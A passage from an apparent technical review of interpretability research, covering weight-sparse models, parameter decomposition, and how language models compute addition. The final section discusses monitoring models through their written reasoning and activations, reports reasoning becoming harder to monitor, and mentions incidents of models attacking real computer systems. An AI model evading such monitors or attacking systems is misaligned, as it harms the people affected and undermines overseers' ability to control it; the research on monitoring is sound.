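In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model describe the places in a text where the predictions changed. A description passed if restoring the weight only in the places described undid at least 75% of the effect, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. On new text, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had descriptions that passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description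 that passes. The descriptions that do pass cover only when a weight matters, so what the weight does still has to be worked out.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and they could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Limiting the number of active neurons may take less computation. The story-writing model above matched an ordinary model with one eighth as many neurons per layer, and its designers estimate that making a layer 2.3 times as wide can make up for a cut from 64 active neurons to 8.

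Using a readable model to understand an existing one requires some link between the two. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", maps that translate its activations to and from those of an ordinary model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to predict the other type. A second edit, to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

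Making a trained network sparse can change how it works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that after such training, only 40 to 50% of the attention heads most important to GPT-2 on two tasks were the same as before. Sparse weights also don't guarantee a simple computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning an image model made its weights more modular, but not its computation.

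### Choosing between bases

The first requirement is that changing a direction alters the output in the way its interpretation predicts, and by more than changing a random direction does. Researchers should test this on the complete network and include kinds of input not used to find the basis, since Drori's shortcut circuits looked correct until they were given inputs in which the two names had the same gender.

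A basis is useful for finding circuits when there are few interactions between its features. Having few active features does not guarantee this, because each one may still affect many others. It is therefore better to count the interactions the network needs to keep its performance, as Bushnaq and colleagues did, than to count active features. Even a sparse description can give the wrong circuit. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example from a toy model with a known circuit, where transcoders whose features can write to many later layers at once could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same behavior.

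Refitting a dictionary to the same network with a new seed tests whether the method is stable, while retraining the network with a new seed tests whether the feature is general. A feature that does not reappear after retraining does not necessarily count against the basis, because addition networks trained with different seeds learn different key frequencies. Both tests should compare subspaces as well as single directions.

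Description length, the number of bits needed to record the activations and any dictionary used to encode them, penalizes large dictionaries. Storing 128 activations at 8 bits each takes 1,024 bits. With a dictionary of 4,096 features, 10 of them active, it takes about 98 bits to record which ones are active and 80 for their strengths, a saving of 846 bits. The dictionary takes about 4.2 million bits, so it shortens the total description only after roughly 5,000 activation vectors, if both descriptions are equally accurate. Doubling the number of features adds another 4.2 million bits for the dictionary and 10 bits for every vector. Feature splitting is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the number of active features or the error by enough to offset the extra bits. A short description can still include directions that the network does not use, so description length is best for choosing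 between bases that have already passed the causal tests.

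## Splitting the weights into separate mechanisms

A transcoder replaces a layer with a function of a different form, which may compute the right output in a way the original weights could not. Even an accurate transcoder doesn't show which weights to change to alter the network's behavior. Some researchers therefore decompose the weights themselves, which, together with nonlinearities such as ReLU, compute the output.

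*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach. The method treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of vectors of the same length, called parameter components. Suppose a network has learned that the sky is blue and stores this fact in weights scattered over several layers. Those weights would form one component, and removing it should affect text about the color of the sky but nothing else. The approach assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input, because mechanisms that were all needed for every input could not be separated.

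### Two mechanisms in one matrix

Take a matrix that receives (1, 0) when one feature is present and (0, 1) when another is:

W = [1, 0.6; 0, 0.8].

It turns the first input into (1, 0) and the second into (0.6, 0.8). Here are two ways to write W as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W = [1, 0; 0, 0] + [0, 0.6; 0, 0.8]

W = [0.8, 0.8; 0.4, 0.4] + [0.2, −0.2; −0.4, 0.4].

A rank-one matrix UVᵀ takes the dot product of its input with V and multiplies U by the result, so it reads from one direction and writes to another. In the first split, the input (1, 0) needs only the first matrix, because the second maps it to (0, 0). In the second split, which comes from the singular vectors of W, the two matrices map the same input to (0.8, 0.4) and (0.2, −0.4). Both matrices are then needed on every input. Both splits sum to W, but only the first separates the mechanisms.

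A matrix can also contain more mechanisms than its rank. In the earlier example of superposition, with three features in two dimensions, the matrix has rank two but has to be split into three parts, one for each feature.

### Training a decomposition

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) introduced the first version to decompose a whole language model. This version has four steps.

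1. Write each weight matrix as U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + ... + Δ, where Δ is whatever the rank-one parts leave over.
2. Train a second network to give each part an importance g between 0 and 1 at every word of the input.
3. Multiply each part by a mask m = g + (1 − g)r, where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with g = 1 stays fully on, while a part with g = 0 can have any strength. The remainder Δ always has g = 0.
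4. Run the original network with the masked weights, compare its output with the normal output, and adjust the parts and the importances.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of five terms. In the table, D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same, and s is one part's gᵖ summed over a batch of text.

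| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | D between the normal output and the output with random r |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same, with r chosen to make D as large as possible |
| Importance | Sum of gᵖ over all parts, averaged over words |
| Frequency | Sum of s log₂(1 + s) over all parts, divided by the number of words |
| Remainder | Average squared entry of Δ |

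The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the importance term comes closer to counting the parts in use. The frequency term discourages combining unrelated mechanisms that fit into a single rank-one part, for example because they write to the same direction. The importance term is the same for one part needed at eight words as for two parts needed at four words each, but the frequency term is 8 log₂ 9, or 25.4, for the single part and only 18.6 for the two together.

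Requiring that the unneeded parts be removable in any combination, fully or partly, rules out mechanisms that the network doesn't have. Suppose a matrix is the single number 1, and a decomposition splits it into 1, 1 and −1. Someone could then claim that text about cats needs only the first part and text about dogs needs only the second. Keeping just the needed part would always give the right output, even though the network uses the same weight for both topics. But if the other two parts can each have any strength from 0 to 1, the matrix for cats can take any value from 0 to 2, so the output can be wrong.

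### From attributions to random masks

Braun and colleagues' original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used the slopes of the network's outputs, without masks, to estimate how much each component mattered on an input. It kept the k components with the highest estimates and trained their sum to reproduce the network's output. A penalty on singular values kept the components simple. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, but each component took as much memory as the entire network. It also required choosing k in advance, and slopes are often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed.

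*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed these problems with rank-one parts, learned importances and random masks. The paper tested the method on a network that squeezes five features into two dimensions, passes them through an identity matrix and recovers them. Given 20 possible parts for the first matrix, the method used five, one for each feature. It split the identity matrix into two parts, both needed on almost every input. The attribution-based method had failed on this network.

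One toy model uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. The earlier, attribution-based method split the matrix leading out of these neurons into about 100 mechanisms, but the stochastic method found 50 parts that are always active together and so form one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of k, but the stochastic method also split the matrix into about 100 parts when they set the importance penalty too high.

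Christensen and Smith extended the method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025). They let a part's importance depend on the surrounding words, and tested this on a small transformer trained to copy symbols from earlier in a sequence. The decomposition recovered the two-head circuit described at the start of this report and needed only one part in each matrix except the one that carries the copied symbol. That matrix needed 11, probably because the network has to distinguish 128 symbols. The first layer's attention pattern differed noticeably from the original, although the final outputs agreed.

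They also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Only 96 parts were active. In the first layer of neurons, two were specific to Bryant's name and one to Woods's. Suppressing the directions of these parts in the original model made it much less likely to output the right sport. The model still output "Tiger Woods" when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected the link from athlete to sport but not the reverse.

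### Why chosen ablations are stricter

Random masks test typical ablations, but the requirement covers every possible ablation. Suppose 1,000 parts judged unnecessary each shift a logit by 0.01, half up and half down. With random masks, the shifts mostly cancel and the logit typically changes by about 0.09. Removing only the 500 parts that lower the logit raises it by 5.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random masks alone, an optimizer could find ablations of "unimportant" parts that made the output worse than random. They therefore added such ablations to training.

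Requiring a decomposition to pass this test perfectly may be too strict. The 1,000 small shifts could be ordinary interference from superposition, and nobody editing the network would remove exactly the 500 that point one way. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the optimizer use the same r for every input in a batch, so it has to find flaws that affect many inputs instead of exploiting the noise in one.

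### Results on a language model

The language model has 67 million weights in four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 parts for its 24 main weight matrices, and training used 9,972 of them. On average, the model needed 205 of those 9,972 parts, or about 2%, for each word.

| Parts kept | Loss | Share of the original training needed to reach this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
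| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

All the parts together nearly reproduce the model. Keeping only the parts needed at each word raises the loss by 0.23, to where it was after 12% of training. Those parts alone therefore miss much of what the model learned later.

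The decomposition also fails the strictest form of its test. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 possible tokens would give at most 10.8. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, therefore describes the requirement as only partly met.

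**Comparison with transcoders.** Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four layers of neurons at once and measured how much the loss rose. With the same number of active elements, the decomposition raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's output. This advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the model's final output. Transcoders trained this way, with 16 active features per layer, raised the loss by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for the decomposition.

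These transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained for. Those trained only on the original model's activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when given activations containing errors from earlier layers. The decomposition raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 across all conditions. This suggests that the decomposition stays closer to the original computation, although training with partly masked layers had also prepared it for changed activations.

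**Feature splitting.** When the number of available parts varied from half to four times the original, the decomposition always used 6,500 to 7,000 of them, by a slightly different count. Transcoders used nearly all their features. 57% of the features in a small transcoder had several close matches in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of the parts in the decompositions. This second comparison is weaker evidence than the steady number of parts in use, because two decompositions have few close matches of any kind.

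**Attention across heads.** Each head has a query matrix for the current word and a key matrix for earlier words. Splitting both turns a head's attention score into a sum over pairs of parts. Apart from an adjustment for distance, it is

score = Σᵢⱼ (Vᵢ · x)(Uᵢ · Uⱼ)(Vⱼ · y),

where x is the current word's vector, y is the earlier word's, i runs over query parts and j over key parts. One pair in the second layer is active on nearly every word and directs attention to recent words in several heads at once. Removing its query part sharply reduced this attention in all of them. A researcher who studied one head at a time would have seen only a piece of this mechanism.

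### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that preserves this prediction. Six parts were enough, and even raised the probability to 0.895. They form two routes:

- Parts in the first layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information to the word "lost". Removing the final part of this route from the full model changes its top prediction to "his".
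- Parts in the third layer respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

The six parts can produce "her", but they don't fully explain the prediction. The probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 when an optimizer chose how strongly to turn on the other parts. A search that allowed for such ablations kept 150 parts, and "her" then retained a probability of 0.443. The six parts leave out what holds back competing predictions in the full model, and the small circuits that Drori found by pruning had a similar weakness.

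For "The prince lost", the search kept 160 parts, including 95 of the same 150. When the model ran on the princess sentence with only the six main parts from the prince sentence, it predicted "his". The model may therefore predict the male pronoun by default, unless information about a female subject overrides it.

These circuits show which parts influence which others, with strengths estimated from slopes. They don't show what function the neurons compute from the parts' outputs, so the explanation is less complete than the one for modular addition.

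### Editing the weights by hand

Each part reads from one direction and writes to another, so a researcher can change its effect without changing when it is active. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part in the third layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its output direction with one that raises the logit of the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

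The hand edit worked, and the researchers compared it with LoRA, a common method that trains a small correction to a weight matrix. With 947 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit, both near emoticons and in other text. With only ten, LoRA had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers chose emoticons because the model had parts devoted to them, so other edits may be harder.

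### Computing cost and partial decompositions

The network that predicts the importances has about 540 million weights, judging by its published dimensions. That is eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the largest models decomposed so far are 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the models for which researchers have published large sets of SAE features.

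One way to reduce the computation is to recover only the mechanisms that the model uses on a particular kind of text. Christensen and Smith did this with GPT-2 by training on only a few inputs, but the parts can then take arbitrary values in directions that those inputs never use. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) avoids this by also training on ordinary text, where the remainder Δ stays on and handles everything outside the target.

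They applied this method to the four-layer model on CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 parts. A model made only of these parts stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but its divergence was at least 2 on every other language tested.

One experiment on a 12-layer model used the abbreviations that Python programmers give two code libraries, "np" for numpy and "pd" for pandas. Exchanging the output directions of the relevant parts made the model swap the abbreviations, with little effect on other text. This is good evidence that the parts match the model's own mechanisms, because training had not optimized them for such a swap.

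Targeting a narrow set of text can merge mechanisms that always occur together in that text. For the two import statements, the targeted method found 77 parts in the four-layer model, while 1,708 parts of the full decomposition are active on the same text. Any of these methods can also miss a backup mechanism, because the penalty on importance favors keeping only one of two mechanisms that do the same job. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this in a toy model deliberately built with backups and found signs of it in the CSS decomposition. Missed backups are a problem for anyone trying to erase a fact from a model, who would need to find every copy.

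### Settings, grouping and uniqueness

Decomposing a new model usually requires adjusting six settings, most of all the importance penalty and two learning rates. If the penalty is too high, the decomposition reproduces the model poorly, and if it is too low, too many parts are active at once. Researchers can check the result against known mechanisms in toy models, but not in language models.

The rank-one parts also have to be grouped into whole mechanisms, which may extend over several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues merge groups when this lowers

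Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ K + α rᵢ),

where sᵢ is the number of times group i is needed, K is the number of groups, and rᵢ is the number of parts in group i. The first term is the cost of naming a group whenever it is needed, and the second is the cost of having more parts to study. The result depends on α, which the researchers did not tune carefully. With 10,000 groups and α = 10, for example, two equally common parts merge if each is needed more than about 60% of the time that the other is. The method compares parts only at the same word, so it can miss mechanisms whose query and key parts act at different words.

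It is unclear whether a large network has a single correct decomposition. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with different random seeds, the average cosine similarity between a part and its closest match in another run was about 0.5 for the input and output directions, compared with 0.13 for untrained parts. For transcoders trained in the usual way, it was 0.81.

Some disagreement between runs is harmless. For example, the two parts of an identity matrix can lie along any pair of perpendicular axes and still describe the same mechanism. If this were the main cause, comparing whole groups of rank-one matrices should remove most of the disagreement. But similarity was 0.28 for single matrices and only 0.32 for groups, so either the grouping is poor or the runs found different mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues think a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

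## Applying the methods to language models and other large networks

Addition is a good test of whether the procedure works beyond small networks. Language models learn it from ordinary text, and researchers already know what an addition circuit can look like. But ordinary sums never wrap round to zero, so they lack the symmetry that made waves the natural basis for modular addition. Decimal notation has a weaker regularity, since the last digit repeats every ten numbers.

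### Waves in pretrained language models

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.7% of held-out questions correctly. Each layer's contribution to the logits, viewed across the possible answers, consisted largely of waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, together with some very long waves.

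For 15 + 93, a wave of period 2 raises the logits of all even numbers, and a wave of period 10 raises those of numbers ending in 8. A wave with a long period raises the logits of numbers near 108 but doesn't single out 108 itself. Zhou and colleagues tested these roles by removing the long-period or short-period waves from the outputs of the attention layers, the layers of neurons, or both. The table gives the accuracy after each removal.

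| Layers changed | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Neurons | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Removing the long waves from the neuron layers tended to make the model miss by 10, 50 or 100, though it still got the last digit right. When the short waves were removed from attention, it missed by less than 6. The neuron layers must also carry some short-wave information, because removing it from both did far more damage than removing it from attention alone.

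The waves came from pretraining on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same design on addition alone, it reached 94.4% accuracy without developing them. GPT-2 small, a smaller model, reached only 54.0% when trained this way, but 100% when it started with number embeddings from a pretrained model.

*Convergent Evolution* examined which properties of the training text matter, using models with about 300 million weights. When every number in the text was replaced with one drawn at random according to the overall number frequencies, the peaks in the embedding's spectrum did not change, but a linear probe could no longer recover the numbers' remainders. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a larger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but probes of its embedding did no better than chance.

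Training on addition can also produce usable waves if the answers are long enough. Language models read text in chunks called tokens. In *Convergent Evolution*, each token held up to three digits, so adding longer numbers required computing sums modulo 1,000. When the whole answer fits in one token, other methods can work, which may explain why GPT-2-XL learned no waves from addition alone.

### A helix for numbers

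Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, without training them further. They used all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, the internal vector for a number a is approximately a fixed matrix times the nine values

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

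As *a* increases, the vector moves steadily along a line while going round four circles at different speeds, so the shape is called a generalized helix.

To test the helix formula, researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's vector with the formula's vector for the right one. This raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, which is 86% of the 8.34 increase from using the model's own vector for the right number. An approximation from nine principal components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. The helix did worse than principal components on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the vectors probably contain structure that the helix misses.

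GPT-J appears to add two numbers, a and b, in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the equals sign. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into logits. With all other neurons held at their averages, about 1% of the neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs of these neurons with fitted waves kept roughly 75% of their performance.

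Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this procedure as the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. Since the Pizza algorithm also uses circles, their experiments are good evidence that GPT-J computes with circles but much weaker evidence that it uses the Clock algorithm.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. In Llama3-8B, they found a circuit made up of a few attention heads and most of the neuron layers. With everything else set to its average, the circuit kept 96% of the correct answer's logit, measured relative to the highest logit. On this scale, the full model scores 100% and averaging every component scores zero.

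They then looked at the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers. Many followed simple rules. One was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to answers with a particular remainder. A program matched 91% of the neurons to at least one such rule. The 96% figure describes the whole circuit, so it does not measure how much of the model's arithmetic these rules explain.

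Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other prompts. Removing neurons for several rules that applied to the same prompt lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models combine small contributions from many partial rules, rather than using a general algorithm or a memorized table.

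### One addition circuit for numbers, months and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed circuit. It tests Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August, and on similar questions about weekdays and hours. The model adds 6 and 8 in the ordinary way to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Months repeat every 12 and the model places them on a circle, but it does not use the waves of period 12 that the task's symmetry suggests.

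They located the addition with distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation for a proposed variable. Just before the neurons of layer 18, copying a few coordinates from another prompt changed the starting month almost perfectly. Just after them, success fell by about 80 percentage points, but copying the coordinates for the answer worked.

To find out what the coordinates contained, Feucht and colleagues copied them from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Across the month questions, it output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time and never a month. For some questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as which month comes twenty months after October, it still output the right sum in 63% of these tests. Such errors therefore often arise when the model converts the sum to a month.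 Feucht and colleagues did not work out how it does this.

In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, do most of the adding. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while keeping them and removing all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. In each group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector whose angle gives the remainder when the answer is divided by the group's period. For 18 + 4, the groups with periods 5, 10 and 20 all give a remainder of 2.

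Changing the waves changed the answers on all the tasks, even though the researchers had found the waves using addition alone. The changes had to be ten times as strong as the original signal, which suggests that the waves do not fully control the layers that follow. The neuron-level results cover only one model and only questions that require adding.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

The heuristic and wave-based accounts conflict less than their papers' titles suggest. A neuron that is active whenever the answer leaves remainder 2 after division by 5 can be described as following either a heuristic or a wave of period 5. In both accounts, many neurons make small contributions that add up to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features are part of the mechanism but not all of it, and their study includes operations for which nobody has found a complete wave-based circuit.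 About 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation.

The main disagreement is about generality. An algorithm for addition should work for numbers of any length, whereas a collection of rules may work only in the range the model was trained on. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports that improving a model's periodic number features did not stop its accuracy from collapsing on numbers with more digits. This result favors the collection of rules, although the model may have failed because the test also requires it to represent longer numbers. The 28 neurons have a systematic structure for small sums, but that does not make them a general method of addition.

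### Modular addition in an image diffusion model

Diffusion models generate images by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer model to add modulo 23, with pictures of the letters A to W representing the numbers 0 to 22. Given pictures of C and W, it should draw a B, because 2 + 22 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 23. They trained on 90% of the pairs and put a + b and b + a either both in the training set or both in the test set, so the model could not answer a test question by reversing a training pair.

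When each letter had one fixed picture, the model memorized the training pairs first and generalized much later, as in other cases of grokking. Its attention weights and the vectors they multiply used mainly frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. Their product contained the terms needed for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The trigonometric identities explained 87 to 96% of the variance at these frequencies along the directions associated with the correct pictures.

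These products were present before the neurons' nonlinearity, which makes the model more like a Clock than are the small transformers whose first-layer inputs formed discs. However, the evidence comes from fitted formulas, which do not show that the model depends on every term.

When Kim and colleagues used 256 different pictures of each letter, the one-layer model no longer generalized, even when they made it wider. It did generalize after they added a layer of neurons before attention, reaching 94% accuracy on new pairs. This layer grouped different pictures of the same letter, so attention received an input closer to a number. An ordinary two-layer model also generalized, so putting a layer of neurons before attention was not essential.

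Kim and colleagues then followed the circuit while the model drew a picture in 50 steps. Partway through, they inserted a noisy picture of a wrong letter. The model could replace it with the correct letter if they inserted it early, but never did from step 20 onward. The activations also changed from a few strong frequencies to a broad mixture as the drawing progressed. Across several moduli and two sets of characters, the point where this change sped up most predicted when correction would fail, with an R² of 0.84. The model seems to work out the answer first and use the remaining steps to improve the picture.

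### Following a language model through training

The best-known transition in language-model training involves the two-head circuit that copies from earlier text. The second head in this circuit is called an induction head. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly early in training, at about the same time as a visible bump appears in the loss and the model's use of earlier text improves sharply. Howe's forecasts relied on the circuit's first head, which forms before the induction head.

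Nikankin and colleagues studied how Pythia-6.9B learned arithmetic by examining copies of the model saved every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The neurons that followed particular rules in the final model took on those roles gradually. At each checkpoint, the researchers compared a circuit containing only these neurons with one containing all the neurons that followed rules at that point. On average, the circuit limited to the final model's neurons accounted for 79% of the larger circuit's contribution.

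Like restricted loss, this comparison measures how well the final mechanism already works at an earlier stage. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer also reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every checkpoint. The results suggest that the model gradually improved one mechanism instead of replacing an earlier one, as the addition networks did when they stopped relying on memorized answers. But step 23,000 was the first checkpoint with good arithmetic, so the study does not show what formed before the ability appeared.

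Tracking the features of a sparse dictionary during training is harder, because fitting a new dictionary at each checkpoint can change the features even if the model has barely changed. A crosscoder can avoid this by describing several checkpoints with one shared set of features. Each feature has a separate vector at each checkpoint, and changes in the vector's length indicate when the feature appeared. A feature that appears before a benchmark score rises is a candidate precursor, but researchers need to intervene on it to test whether the later ability depends on it.

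### The cost of analysis by hand

Even finding the relevant neurons takes considerable computation. GPT-J has more than 440,000 neurons, so testing each one separately on 100 prompts would take about 44 million runs. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead used attribution patching, which estimates a neuron's effect as

(difference in its activation between two prompts) × (slope of the answer's logit with respect to that activation).

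If a neuron's activation differs by 2 and the slope of the logit with respect to that activation is 0.3, the estimated effect on the logit is 0.6. One calculation gives the slopes for all neurons. The estimate can be badly wrong when the logit does not change linearly with the activation, so researchers still have to test the selected neurons directly.

Automating the interpretation is more difficult. The program that sorted neurons into arithmetic rules compared the prompts on which each neuron contributed most with the prompts that fit a rule, and accepted a match when the overlap was above 60%. It could process thousands of neurons, but Nikankin and colleagues had written the list of rules after looking at activation patterns themselves, so the program could not discover a kind of rule missing from the list.

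Language models can now also propose descriptions, as they did for individual neurons and weights in the sparse models described earlier. Barez and colleagues also discuss AI agents for interpretability and propose guardrails. Researchers can test such agents on the small algorithmic networks by comparing their explanations with circuits that people have already checked. The test should include interventions on new inputs, because an agent might fluently describe a familiar algorithm from what it has read rather than from what it found in the network.

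With the proof method for permutation networks, an agent could supply the neuron labels without anyone having to trust the agent. Extending the method to language models would require much tighter bounds than researchers have now.

### Complete explanations or tools for current problems

Researchers disagree about whether to keep working toward complete explanations of large models. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. The change is notable because Nanda had led the study of addition modulo 113. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommended judging methods on testable tasks that stand in for safety problems in current models.

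A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to break models into understandable components and describe how they interact. It now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating internal activity into text has been more successful.

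Lindsey's case also rests on changes in the models. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Tools that inspect activations could detect some of what the text leaves out. Anthropic also needs these tools to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems.

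The Jacobian lens is a partial tool that uses the average slopes between a middle layer and the model's output to read out concepts represented in that layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, calculating slopes for each group and giving little weight to groups with poor readouts. In their preliminary tests, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate concepts used in the model's reasoning. The lens lists concepts but doesn't show how the model computed or used them.

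This may be enough for a monitor that only has to flag a dangerous plan. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. The month questions show why stopping at a readout is risky. A tool that found the circle of months in Llama would have described a real representation but could have led researchers to the wrong explanation of how the model adds.

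Other researchers still pursue full decomposition. Barez and colleagues list it and pragmatic work as two of six orientations in the field. The strongest practical argument for full decomposition is that researchers edited the emoticon mechanism in the 67-million-weight language model by hand, although that decomposition reproduced the model imperfectly and varied from run to run.

The two aims can overlap. A safety team could apply Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted decomposition to an unwanted behavior, but if the decomposition missed backup mechanisms, the behavior would be hard to remove reliably.
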